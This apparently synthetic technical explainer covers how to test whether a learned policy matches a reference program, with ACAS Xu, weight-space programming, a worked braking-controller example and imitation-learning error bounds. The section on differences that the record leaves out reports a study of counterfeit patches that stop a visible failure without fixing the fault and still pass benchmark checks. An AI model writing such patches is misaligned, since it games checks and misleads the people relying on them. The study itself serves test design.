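# Testing whether a learned policy behaves like a reference program

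## The learned policy, the reference program and the claim that they agree

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state of some system. A program that plays a board game follows one, and so does an autopilot that turns an aircraft away from traffic. Often a working policy already exists, as source code or a stored table, and somebody wants the same behaviour in another form: a neural network trained on the original, a network whose weights a language model has written out, or new code that a model has generated. The original is the *reference program* and the copy is the *learned policy*, however its makers produced it. They claim that the copy does what the original does. The methods for testing that claim come from two older fields. In software testing, engineers run two implementations on the same input and compare the results, a method called differential testing. In formal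 verification, a solver or an exhaustive search tries to prove that a statement holds for every input.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, defines a policy as a function π: S → Act that takes a state s from a set S and returns one action π(s) from those available in s. The action depends only on the current state, so a controller with a memory fits the definition as long as the state includes whatever the controller remembers. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, for example, has its own previous advisory as one of seven state variables. If the reference program uses a remembered value and the tester leaves that value out of the state, two situations in which the reference acts differently are represented by the same state, and that state has no single right action to test against.

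A *trace* is the sequence of states and actions produced by running a policy from a start state. A state is *reachable* if some permitted run visits it. In verification, a *counterexample* is a case that breaks a specification. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that it may be a single state or an entire execution trace. In an equivalence check, the reference program takes the place of the specification, so a counterexample is a concrete state or trace on which the learned policy and the reference program disagree.

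### Why copy a program that already works

For ACAS Xu, the reason was storage. The system is the unmanned-aircraft version in a larger family of collision avoidance systems, and it gives one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3.0 degrees per second. Its designers used dynamic programming, which works backwards from outcomes to the value of each action, to produce a table with a score for every advisory in every state. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that this table began at hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping states in regions where the scores vary smoothly cut it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still took more than 2 GB. Modern hardware holds that easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft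 is slow and expensive. The designers therefore wanted something that old avionics could run, which meant getting below about 120 MB.

Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees, which split the table by a series of threshold tests. Trees of up to 100 MB recommended a different action from the table in more than 6 per cent of states. A neural network of 2.4 MB did better. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a network can get every score almost right and still put the wrong advisory first. To address this, they used an asymmetric loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), with a heavier penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating one of the others. A single network also took longer to run than a table lookup, so the developers replaced it with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until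 loss of vertical separation. Together they need less than 3 MB, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

A newer way to make a copy is *weight-space programming*, in which a general-purpose language model reads or writes a network's weights directly as numbers, guided by a description in words. It involves no training by gradient descent, the usual method of fitting a network to data through repeated small adjustments. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) takes this definition from a blog post by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* dates the post to 2 November 2026. The term covers repairs as well as new networks, and in one of the group's experiments the model fixed a failing control network by editing 3.5 per cent of its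 weights.

This works because networks built from rectified linear units, which compute relu(z) = max(0, z), can express rules about whole numbers exactly. For a whole number x and a constant c, Gross gives the step function

relu(x − c + 1) − relu(x − c),

which equals 1 if x ≥ c and 0 otherwise. With c = 39, an input of 38 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 39 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 50 gives 12 − 11 = 1. Several such conditions combine in one further unit. If g₁ to gₘ are each 0 or 1, then relu(g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1)) equals 1 only when all of them are 1. A rule with two "at least" conditions thus takes four units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, plus a large weight from that last unit to the output for the chosen action.

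Networks made this way look very different from trained ones. In the best-known experiment, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote a network for the video game Breakout in a single reply, with no tools. The network had 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Takehi's group reported a score of 517 for it. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They then had two language models translate an Astra-written Breakout network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights but could not run the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This is also a claim of agreement with a reference, but here the reference was the network.

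It is less clear whether a network is worth having when the rules are known. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, lists the hoped-for benefits as a small, fixed amount of computation per step, no language model at run time, and the option of further training. To test them, Lehmann gave language models the source code of each game in 20 unpublished families and scored what they wrote on levels they had not seen. Given a fixed architecture and feedback on their attempts, the four strongest models wrote networks that solved 33 to 56 per cent of episodes. The same models' Python programs solved 97 to 100 per cent and took less time per step. Further training by a standard reinforcement-learning method removed most of the networks' success. Lehmann acknowledges that results may differ for tasks without a compact program. Where a good program exists, a written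 network seems worth having only for reasons outside the task, such as hardware that runs only networks.

Coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code with little supervision, also copy reference programs. A team may ask one to port a slow Python routine to a compiled language or rewrite it for a graphics processor. The old routine is then the reference program and the new one is the copy, even if neither involves a neural network, and the team can't simply trust the agent to have copied it correctly.

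### A braking controller with one defect

A toy controller makes all this concrete, and it is small enough to check by hand. A vehicle approaches an obstacle. Its state has three parts: the gap g to the obstacle, from 0 to 99; the speed v, from 0 to 9; and a flag b, which is 1 if the last action was to brake and 0 otherwise. That makes 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 states. At each step the controller either brakes or does not. Let D(v) = v(v + 1)/2, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to v. The reference program brakes when

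- g ≤ D(v) + 2, if b = 0;
- g ≤ D(v) + 6, if b = 1.

Braking lowers v by 1 and not braking raises it by 1, but v always stays between 0 and 9. Then g falls by the new v, to a minimum of 0, and b records the action. Every run starts with b = 0. A gap of 0 with a speed above 0 is a collision.

Here is the reference program's trace from a gap of 20 and a speed of 4:

| Step | g | v | b | Brakes if g is at most | Action |
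|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 12 | do not brake |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 17 | brake |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 16 | brake |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 | brake |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 | brake |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | brake |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | brake |

From step 6 on, the vehicle stands still with a gap of 5. The flag keeps it there. If b were 0, the threshold at speed 0 would be 2, the gap would exceed it, and the vehicle would start to creep forward again.

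The learned policy follows the same rules, except that at speeds 8 and 9 it ignores b and always uses D(v) + 2 as its braking threshold. At speed 8, where D(8) = 36, the reference program brakes at gaps up to 42 when b = 1, while the learned policy brakes only up to 38. At speed 9, where D(9) = 45, the two thresholds are 51 and 47. The two therefore disagree only when b = 1, for gaps of 39 to 42 at speed 8 and 48 to 51 at speed 9. That is 8 of the 2,000 states, or 0.4 per cent.

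One counterexample is the state (g, v, b) = (39, 8, 1). The reference program brakes there, and the next state is (32, 7, 1). The learned policy does not brake, and the next state is (30, 9, 0). A language model writing the weights could cause this error just by leaving out the units that combine the flag with the two highest speeds. A training set with few examples of braking at high speed could have the same effect.

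### Agreement, score and safety

People who evaluate policies usually want to know how well a policy performs, or whether it can ever do something forbidden. Whether it agrees with a reference program is a separate question, and a good result on any one of the three doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

A learned policy can perform better than its reference program without agreeing with it exactly. In simulated encounters, the ACAS Xu network of Julian and colleagues did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one. They attribute the gain to the network being a continuous function, which smooths over artefacts of the table's grid. The different scores show that the two don't agree exactly, since policies that always gave the same advisory would have earned the same scores. A program can also match a network that plays badly. Goworek and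 colleagues also had Breakout networks by weaker writers translated into Python, including one that scored 14 and one that scored 1, and the translations matched those networks in every tested state, flaws included.

A safety property is a statement about the policy's behaviour that does not mention a reference, such as "the vehicle never collides". Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a solver that looks for an input on which a network violates such a statement, and used it to test ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. One property required that the advisory "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report the behaviour as acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. That failure does not show that the networks differ from the table,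 which might behave the same way. Another property required the network to either repeat the previous advisory or give "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The solver found an input that violated this property and on which the network differed from the table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. A property check can therefore find a disagreement, but only if someone has thought of a property that covers it.

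In the braking controller example, a policy that brakes in all 2,000 states collides only from starts where every policy collides, so no policy can do better on the collision test. Yet it agrees with the reference program in only 430 states, and it never moves from a standstill. The reference program itself can collide. From (18, 5, 0) the gap is 1 above the threshold, so the vehicle speeds up to 6 and the gap shrinks to 12. Braking from speed 6 to a stop takes a distance of 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15, so the vehicle hits the obstacle three steps later at speed 3. A perfect copy of the program would hit it too, and an equivalence check would be right to pass that copy.

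### Check, counterexample, repair, recheck

A failed check is useful because it gives the developer a specific case to work on. Checks are usually run in a loop. Each check compares the learned policy with the reference program and returns a counterexample if it finds one. A person or a model then changes the learned policy, and the check runs again. If a check runs out of time with neither a proof nor a counterexample, it returns UNKNOWN.

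With 2,000 states, the check can try them all. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, checked six written networks this way, on games with up to 104,399 reachable positions. Suppose the check on the braking controller returns (39, 8, 1). If a developer patches only that state, seven others remain wrong. Seeing the pattern and restoring the flag at speed 8 removes four of the eight disagreements, and the recheck then returns a state at speed 9, such as (48, 9, 1). After a second repair, the recheck finds no disagreements. The number of rounds therefore depends on how far the person or model doing the repair generalises from each counterexample.

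Gross automated a loop of this kind, using a safety requirement as the final test instead of a reference program. A language model writes all the weights of a policy network. If a dataset of optimal actions is available, the language model then receives the states where the network's actions differ from the dataset's, and edits the weights. Next, a model checker, a program that follows the policy through every reachable state, computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement. If that probability is too low, the language model receives it along with sample states and the network's actions in them, and edits the weights again. This repeats up to a fixed number of rounds.

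Gross ran the loop six times on a requirement about fuel reserves. In one run, edits based on the dataset raised the network's accuracy on optimal actions to 98.4 per cent but made it violate the requirement. One round of feedback from the model checker corrected this. Editing shared weights can change the network's action in states the edit wasn't meant to affect, so a recheck has to cover the states that passed before as well as the ones that failed.

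## What it can mean for two policies to behave the same

A repair loop stops when a check finds no more disagreements, so its result depends on what the check counts as a disagreement. Six definitions of sameness are common, and some are much stricter than others. Many policies score each action and take the one with the highest score. Let f₁(s) and f₂(s) be the lists of scores that the reference program and the learned policy compute in state s, and π₁(s) and π₂(s) the actions they take.

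| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equal outputs | f₁(s) = f₂(s) in every state s |
| Outputs within a tolerance ε | The distance ‖f₁(s) − f₂(s)‖ is at most ε in every state s |
| Same top-ranked action (top-1 equivalence) | The same action has the highest score in every state s |
| Equal actions in reachable states | π₁(s) = π₂(s) in every state that a permitted run visits |
| Equal traces up to horizon T | From every permitted start, both policies produce the same states and actions for T steps |
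| Equal outcomes | From every permitted start, both policies get the same result, such as the same return (total reward) or probability of success |

The implications below assume that both policies are deterministic and break ties in the same way. Equal outputs imply everything else in the table. Top-1 equivalence implies equal actions in reachable states, which imply equal traces up to any horizon. Equal traces imply equal outcomes if the outcome depends only on steps inside the horizon. A tolerance on outputs neither implies top-1 equivalence nor follows from it. None of the implications works in reverse, except that equal traces at every horizon imply equal actions in every reachable state.

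A reference program written as ordinary code often returns only an action, without scores. For such a program, equal outputs and top-1 equivalence both mean that the policy takes the same action as the program in every state. A tolerance makes sense only if the actions are numbers, such as steering angles.

### Scores and the actions they lead to

As with the nearly equal advisory scores in ACAS Xu, a small change in scores can change the action. If the reference program scores braking at 0.50 and not braking at 0.49, and the learned policy reverses them, each score differs by only 0.01 but the policies act differently. Conversely, scores of 1 and 0 lead to the same action as scores of 100 and 0, although the first scores differ by 99. This also happens with real networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) compared networks that recognise handwritten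 digits before and after pruning, which removes some of a network's units. On some sets of inputs, testing for close scores and testing for the same top-scoring digit gave different results for the same pair of networks.

The margin between the best score and the others connects the two definitions. If the reference program's best score exceeds every other by more than 2ε, a copy whose scores are all within ε of the program's must choose the same action, because the best score can fall by at most ε and any other score can rise by at most ε.

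Instead of fixing ε in advance, a tester can measure how far apart two networks get. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, call this measure the approximate bisimulation error. In computer science, two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other. A feedforward network only turns an input into an output, so for two such networks the idea reduces to the largest distance between their outputs on a shared input x from a set X:

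d = sup ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖, over all x in X.

To compute d, Xiang and Shao merge the two networks into one and give both parts the same input. If one part has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged. A last layer subtracts one output from the other, and a reachability tool then computes the set of values that this difference can take. The computed set may be larger than the true one, so the resulting ε is an upper bound.

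They applied the method to 27 of the ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units, and trained a smaller network with two layers of 10 to imitate each one. The measured distance ε between the two ranged from 0.0013 to 0.1838. They then checked a safety property on the small networks, widening the unsafe region by ε to allow for the difference. For 18 networks the small version stayed outside the widened region, which proves the original safe. In one case this cut the time for the safety check from 94 seconds to 0.2. The other nine checks were inconclusive, and checking the originals directly showed that six were safe and three unsafe. The method proved safety only when ε was small. It was at most 0.0254 for the 18 networks proved safe this way, and at least 0.0369 for the six safe networks with inconclusive checks.

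Teuber and colleagues consider full top-1 equivalence usually impossible to establish over large sets of inputs, because pruning always changes some decisions. They propose a weaker relation, δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the same top action only where the reference network is confident. Softmax rescales the network's scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the network counts as confident when some action's share is at least δ. With two actions and δ = 0.9, the winning score has to lead by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. This relation seems reasonable for classifying images, where a low-confidence reference is a poor guide, but it suits a controller less well. All eight disagreements in the braking example lie within 3 units of the gap at which the reference program stops braking. A version of that program that assigned scores to actions would probably have low confidence there,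 and the relation would then ignore the defect.

### What it costs to prove top-1 equivalence

With 2,000 states, a computer can compare the two policies' actions in each one, but it can't list every input to a network whose inputs are continuous. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks whose inputs fill a polytope, a region with flat sides. They do this by showing that the opposite problem, deciding whether the networks disagree on any input, is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

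A short proof of disagreement is a list of which ReLU units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving 0). With these fixed, both networks are linear functions of the input. A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can then find the largest lead of some action j over action k in the second network, among inputs where the first network ranks k highest. If that lead is above zero, the networks disagree. This check is quick because linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

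The harder half of the proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three terms with "or". ReLU networks can compute such formulas. With 1 for true and 0 for false:

- 1 − q gives "not q";
- 1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) gives "q₁ or q₂ or q₃";
- the sum of n clauses equals n only if all of them are true.

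Further constraints keep the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. This gives a network f and a set of strict linear constraints on its input and output, which some input satisfies if and only if the formula has a solution.

Teuber and colleagues turn this into a pair of networks with two outputs each. One network outputs the first output of f plus 1 and the same value minus 1, so its first output is always larger. The other computes d, the largest amount by which any constraint is exceeded, and outputs d and −d. If every constraint holds, d is negative and the second output is larger. The two networks therefore disagree on some input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast, general method for checking top-1 equivalence could also solve 3SAT.

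It is much easier to show that two networks disagree than that they agree. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running both networks on it. No form of short proof is known to exist for every pair that agrees, and the time that known methods take can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Two ACAS Xu networks have 600 units between them, which allows up to 2⁶⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Solvers rule out large groups of patterns at once, so many pairs are easy to check, but there is no guarantee that any given pair will be. In one set of tests on pruned digit-recognition networks, Teuber and colleagues posed 1,199 questions about top-1 equivalence, each covering only limited changes to a single image. The better of two versions of their tool proved agreement in 895 cases, found a counterexample in 74, and left 230 unresolved.

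### States that a run can reach

Top-1 equivalence also covers states that no run ever visits. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey from 2026, calls the states reachable from a given set of starts the *forward reachable set*. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) gives the formula for a single step. If F(x, a) is the state that follows when the policy takes action a in state x, then

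R₁(X) = { F(x, π(x)) : x in X }.

Applying the formula repeatedly and collecting the results gives every reachable state. The policy π appears in the formula, so two policies can have different reachable sets. An equivalence check needs only the reference program's set. The policies visit the same states until they first disagree, so the first disagreement in any run happens in a state the reference program also reaches. In continuous systems, tools usually compute an outer bound on the reachable set. If the policies agree everywhere inside the bound, they agree on every reachable state, but a disagreement inside it may lie in a state no run visits.

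In the braking example, if all 1,000 states with b = 0 are permitted starts, the reference program reaches 1,182 states, made up of those 1,000 and 182 with b = 1. The two policies differ in eight states, of which only (39, 8, 1) is reachable.

The four disagreements at speed 9 all have b = 1, which means that the vehicle has just braked. Braking lowers any speed above 0 by 1, so the vehicle would have had to be travelling at 10. The maximum is 9, so b = 1 never occurs at speed 9. At speed 8 with b = 1, the vehicle has just slowed from 9 and moved 8 units, so gaps of 39 to 42 must have been 47 to 50 one step earlier. The flag b was 0 then, and with b = 0 both policies brake at speed 9 only for gaps up to 47. A gap of 47 therefore leads to (39, 8, 1), and no state leads to the other three.

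If a developer corrects that one state, the two policies produce equal traces from every permitted start, although they still differ in seven states. Whether those seven matter depends on which starts are permitted. If the controller could restart while braking with b = 1, all seven could become start states, and the policies would no longer be equivalent.

A test with a short horizon can miss a disagreement even at a reachable state. Before the correction, 30 of the 1,000 starts lead to (39, 8, 1). In one of them, the vehicle starts from a standstill with a gap of 92, speeds up for nine steps, brakes once at (47, 9, 0) and reaches (39, 8, 1) at step 10. The two policies choose the same first ten actions and differ on the eleventh.

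*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves that controllers extracted from trained networks are exactly equivalent to the reference program on runs of any length. It distinguishes this claim from two others, that results match on samples and that the trained network is also exactly equivalent. Extending the proofs to the network requires further assumptions about how it behaves, which finite experiments alone cannot establish.

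### Ties, random choices and hidden memory

Top-1 equivalence becomes ambiguous when two actions share the highest score. Teuber and colleagues require every action with the top score in the first network to also have the top score in the second. Scores of (2, 1) in the first network and (2, 2) in the second meet this condition, even though the second policy might take either action. If the two networks' scores are swapped, the condition fails, even if both policies break ties in favour of the first action and so act alike. It is safer to treat the tie-breaking rule as part of each policy and compare the actions the policies take.

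Ties are easy to create by accident. Suppose a network scores braking as the reference program's threshold minus g, and not braking as 0. The scores are equal in 20 states, one for each combination of speed and flag. The reference program brakes in all 20, because it brakes whenever g is at most the threshold. A network that resolved ties by not braking would be wrong in all of them, including (47, 9, 0).

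A policy can also settle a tie by chance. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, train networks to imitate expert policies that choose at random among the top-scoring actions. A random policy assigns a probability to each action, and two such policies are the same if they assign the same probabilities in every state. Comparing single choices doesn't test this, because two identical policies that brake with probability 0.5 will choose different actions half the time.

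Testers can give both policies the same seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, so that both draw the same random numbers. Comparing their actions is then a stricter test than comparing their probabilities. A policy that brakes when the draw is below 0.5 and one that brakes when it is 0.5 or above have the same probabilities, but they disagree on every draw. The test only works if the seed controls the randomness. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) tested repairs to robot navigation software in a physics simulator. Each run had its own seed, but no part of the simulation used it, so repeated runs differed only because of small variations in timing.

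Hidden memory can make a deterministic policy look random. In the braking example, the reference program's action depends on the flag b as well as gap and speed for 40 of the 1,000 combinations of gap and speed. At a gap of 39 and a speed of 8, for instance, the program brakes only if it has just braked. A tester who recorded only gap and speed could conclude that it was choosing at random. If the tester can't access a policy's memory, they can reset both policies and compare whole traces from the start.

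### Equal outcomes and a single wrong state

Different behaviour can lead to the same outcome. Suppose a variant of the reference program brakes in the state (99, 0, 0) and is otherwise unchanged. From a standstill at a gap of 99, it waits for one step and then drives as the original does. Every run still ends in the same way, with the same final gap, but the two programs' traces from that start differ.

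People often use the share of matching actions as a rough measure of equivalence, but it can be badly misleading about outcomes. Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate this with Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses a slippery grid to reach a target without falling into a hole. A learned policy might copy an expert in every state but one, and in that state steer into a hole. Its accuracy would be nearly perfect, yet it could do much worse than the expert in play. How much worse depends on how often runs pass through that state. In the braking example, the learned policy matches the reference program in 99.6 per cent of states. Seven of its eight errors never affect a run, but the other leads to a collision.

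Chakraborty and colleagues therefore compare average rewards over simulated runs. If rewards always lie between a and b, then

n ≥ (b − a)² / (2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

independent runs are enough to bring the average within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a game that scores 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, 738 runs of each policy give a margin of 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. In their own experiment, on 1,000 random Frozen Lake layouts with 100 games on each, the expert won 93 per cent of games and the network trained on its decisions won 81 per cent. That difference is large enough to show that the policies are not equivalent. Equal win rates would not have shown that they were.

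### Differences that the record leaves out

Every comparison of running systems relies on a record of their runs, which may omit what differs between them. Tuzikov tested how much this matters in robot software by writing counterfeit patches for 11 known defects. These patches stop the visible failure without repairing the fault. The benchmark's own rule was that each run must fall within limits fitted to runs of the properly repaired software. All 11 counterfeits passed, as did five correct repairs written as a control.

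Part of the problem was the rule, which checked runs one at a time. Tuzikov reanalyzed the same recordings using a statistical test of whether two groups of runs come from the same distribution. At a significance level of 0.01, the test rejected four of the 11 counterfeits and none of the correct repairs. At 0.05, it rejected seven counterfeits but also one correct repair. For random systems, comparing distributions found differences that the rule had missed.

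Changing the rule could not catch the remaining counterfeits. The test records only part of the running system's state. If a counterfeit and a correct repair produce the same record, every rule based on that record must give them the same verdict, however strict it is and however many runs it covers. In one of Tuzikov's cases, setting a parameter to zero made the software divide by zero. The correct repair replaced the zero with a permitted value. The counterfeit accepted any new value, reported success and stored the value in a variable that nothing else read. Legitimate changes to the parameter therefore had no effect either, but this did not alter how the robot moved, and the test did not record which value the software was using.

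The counts come from 11 defects in one navigation system and one author's counterfeits, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, but the argument about o does not depend on them. Tuzikov's remedy is to record more, such as the planner's internal state and the commands sent to the motors. Recording more also helps with the braking variant that waits for one step at a gap of 99. Recording only collisions and final gaps doesn't distinguish it from the reference program, but recording every action reveals the difference at the first step.

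## Comparing traces step by step, and how far to trust the reference

A tester has to decide whose actions move the system from one state to the next. In a *lockstep comparison*, the reference program's actions move it. In a *closed-loop comparison*, the reference program and the learned policy each control their own copy of the system. In both, code called a harness sets up the runs, passes states to the policies and compares what they return.

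### Two ways to run the comparison

A lockstep comparison has five steps:

1. Put the system in a permitted start state, fix the random seed and clear both policies' memories.
2. Give both policies the current state and ask each for an action.
3. If the actions differ, record the step, the state and both actions.
4. Apply the reference program's action to get the next state.
5. Go back to step 2 until the run ends or reaches the horizon T.

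Step 4 also has to update any memory the policies use. In the braking example, the flag b must record what the reference program did, even if the learned policy proposed something else. Suppose the learned policy keeps its own flag. At (39, 8, 1) it proposes not to brake and sets its flag to 0. The reference program brakes, so the vehicle moves to a gap of 32 at speed 7. With b = 1, the threshold is 34 and both policies would brake. But with its own flag at 0, the learned policy uses a threshold of 30 and doesn't brake. The harness then reports a second disagreement in a state where the policies agree, and two more false ones in the next two steps.

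A closed-loop comparison has four steps:

1. Start two copies of the system in the same state with the same seed.
2. Run one policy in each copy, up to the horizon T, and save both traces.
3. Read the traces from the beginning and stop where the states or actions first differ, or where only one trace has ended.
4. Report that step, the last state the traces share, and how each run ended.

The shared seed keeps the two copies of the game alike only until their actions differ. After that, one copy might draw a random number for an event that never happens in the other, and their later draws would no longer match.

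Here are both policies' closed-loop traces from (47, 9, 0):

| Step | Reference program's state | Action | Learned policy's state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (47, 9, 0) | brake | (47, 9, 0) | brake |
| 1 | (39, 8, 1) | brake | (39, 8, 1) | do not brake |
| 2 | (32, 7, 1) | brake | (30, 9, 0) | brake |
| 3 | (26, 6, 1) | brake | (22, 8, 1) | brake |
| 4 | (21, 5, 1) | brake | (15, 7, 1) | brake |
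| 5 | (17, 4, 1) | do not brake | (9, 6, 1) | brake |
| 6 | (12, 5, 0) | brake | (4, 5, 1) | brake |
| 7 | (8, 4, 1) | brake | (0, 4, 1) | collision |
| 8 | (5, 3, 1) | brake | | |
| 9 | (3, 2, 1) | brake | | |
| 10 | (2, 1, 1) | brake | | |
| 11 | (2, 0, 1) | brake | | |

The reference program releases the brake once, at a gap of 17, and stops at a gap of 2. The learned policy reaches speed 9 at a gap of 30. Stopping from that speed takes a distance of 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36, so a collision is already certain, and it happens at speed 4.

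A lockstep comparison from this start visits only the states in the reference program's column. It finds the disagreement at step 1 but doesn't reveal the collision. If the learned policy had a second fault at (9, 6, 1), lockstep would miss that too, unless another start led there.

The closed-loop comparison shows the collision, but counting the differences between the two traces overstates the number of faults. The states differ at every step from step 2 on, and the actions differ at steps 1 and 5. Only the action at step 1 is a fault, because at step 5 the learned policy is in state (9, 6, 1), where the reference program would also brake. To separate faults from their consequences, the tester can run the reference program on each state in the learned policy's trace and compare the actions.

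Failing traces are often longer than necessary. The earlier run from a gap of 92, for instance, has ten matching actions before the disagreement. To shorten such a trace, the tester cuts everything after the first disagreement, then restarts the comparison from later and later states and keeps the shortest version that still fails. The state (39, 8, 1) fails by itself, but runs must start with b = 0, so the shortest permitted trace starts at (47, 9, 0) and has two decisions. Restarting from later states requires a harness that can restore a saved state, including memories and the random number generator. Without one, the tester has to remove events from the run and replay it each time to see whether it still fails.

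### How small error rates add up

If two deterministic policies run from the same starts with the same seeds and horizon, lockstep and closed-loop comparison always agree on whether the policies ever choose different actions, because the runs are identical until the first difference. Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues, in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, prove a similar result for systems with random transitions. They define the non-divergent path length as the number of steps before the policies first choose different actions, and show that its expected value is the same whichever policy controls the system.

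They used this measure to judge decision trees trained to copy neural-network controllers. In the video game Pong, where a game lasts about 1,600 steps, trees trained on complete games diverged from the network almost immediately. One cause was that the trees received only seven numbers computed from the screen images, so situations that gave the network different inputs could give a tree the same input.

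A tester who accepts occasional disagreements needs to know how much they can cost. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the reference program, averaged over the states in the reference program's own runs of T steps. Lockstep comparison estimates this rate. If the reference program is deterministic and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

J(learned) ≤ J(reference) + T²ε,

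where J is the expected total cost of a run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell.

A run of T steps with an error rate of ε per step contains Tε disagreements on average, so the probability of at least one is at most Tε. After a disagreement, the learned policy may be in states where nobody has measured its error rate, and it could incur the full cost of 1 at each of up to T steps. Multiplying that probability by the maximum cost of T gives a bound of T²ε. The total cost can't exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. Once ε reaches 1/T, the bound is T, which holds for any policy.

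Costs really can grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts a sequence one output at a time. Its error rate is ε when it receives the correct previous output, but in use it receives its own. The expected number of mistakes is then

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

This formula fits a sequence of yes-or-no outputs in which one mistake reverses every later output until another mistake reverses them back. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, lockstep comparison finds an average of one wrong output per run, while closed-loop comparison finds about 29.

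A second bound is lower when mistakes are easy to recover from. If ε is the error rate in the learned policy's own runs, and one wrong action followed by the reference program's actions adds at most u to the cost, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. This is why DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, collects states from the learner's runs. In the braking example, a wrong action at (39, 8, 1) leads to (30, 9, 0), from which even the reference program would collide, but waiting for one step at a gap of 99 adds almost nothing to the cost.

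Counting runs that contain a disagreement, instead of counting steps, gives a simpler result. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines ρ as the probability that two policies disagree at least once in a run. Like the expected non-divergent path length, ρ is the same whichever policy chooses the actions. If a run's total reward always lies between 0 and R, the learned policy's expected total reward is at most Rρ below the reference program's, with no separate factor for run length.

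Suppose a tester runs the braking comparison for 20 steps from each of the 1,000 permitted starts. Of the 20,000 decisions, 30 differ, so ε is 0.0015 and the policies agree 99.85 per cent of the time. If each collision counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the quadratic bound is 0.6 extra collisions per run. The 30 disagreements fall in 30 different runs, so ρ is 0.03 and the run-level bound is 0.03 extra collisions per run. The run-level bound is exact here because all 30 runs end in a collision that the reference program avoids. The share of runs with any disagreement is therefore more useful to report than the share of matching decisions.

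Researchers also debate whether training can avoid quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no method can avoid it without further assumptions, even if the learner can query the expert. Foster and colleagues show that training can avoid it when the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same rule at every time step (as most learned policies do), and the class of possible policies includes the expert. These results concern how many demonstrations a learner needs, so they don't reduce the harm that a given measured error rate can cause in a finished copy.

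Continuous actions are harder to compare. Two controllers that output steering angles will rarely match exactly, so the tester has to allow a tolerance. Tiny deviations can also grow. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, it becomes almost 14,000 times larger in 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for broad classes of learning methods, there are problems where errors grow exponentially with the horizon, however long the demonstrations are. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this as evidence that changing the learning procedure isn't enough, and studies other remedies.

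These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues trained copies of a controller for a simulated walking robot, also with continuous actions, and found that the loss did not grow with the horizon. Whether it grows depends on the system, so a tolerance for single steps means little until the tester has also compared whole runs.

### Porting a game-playing program

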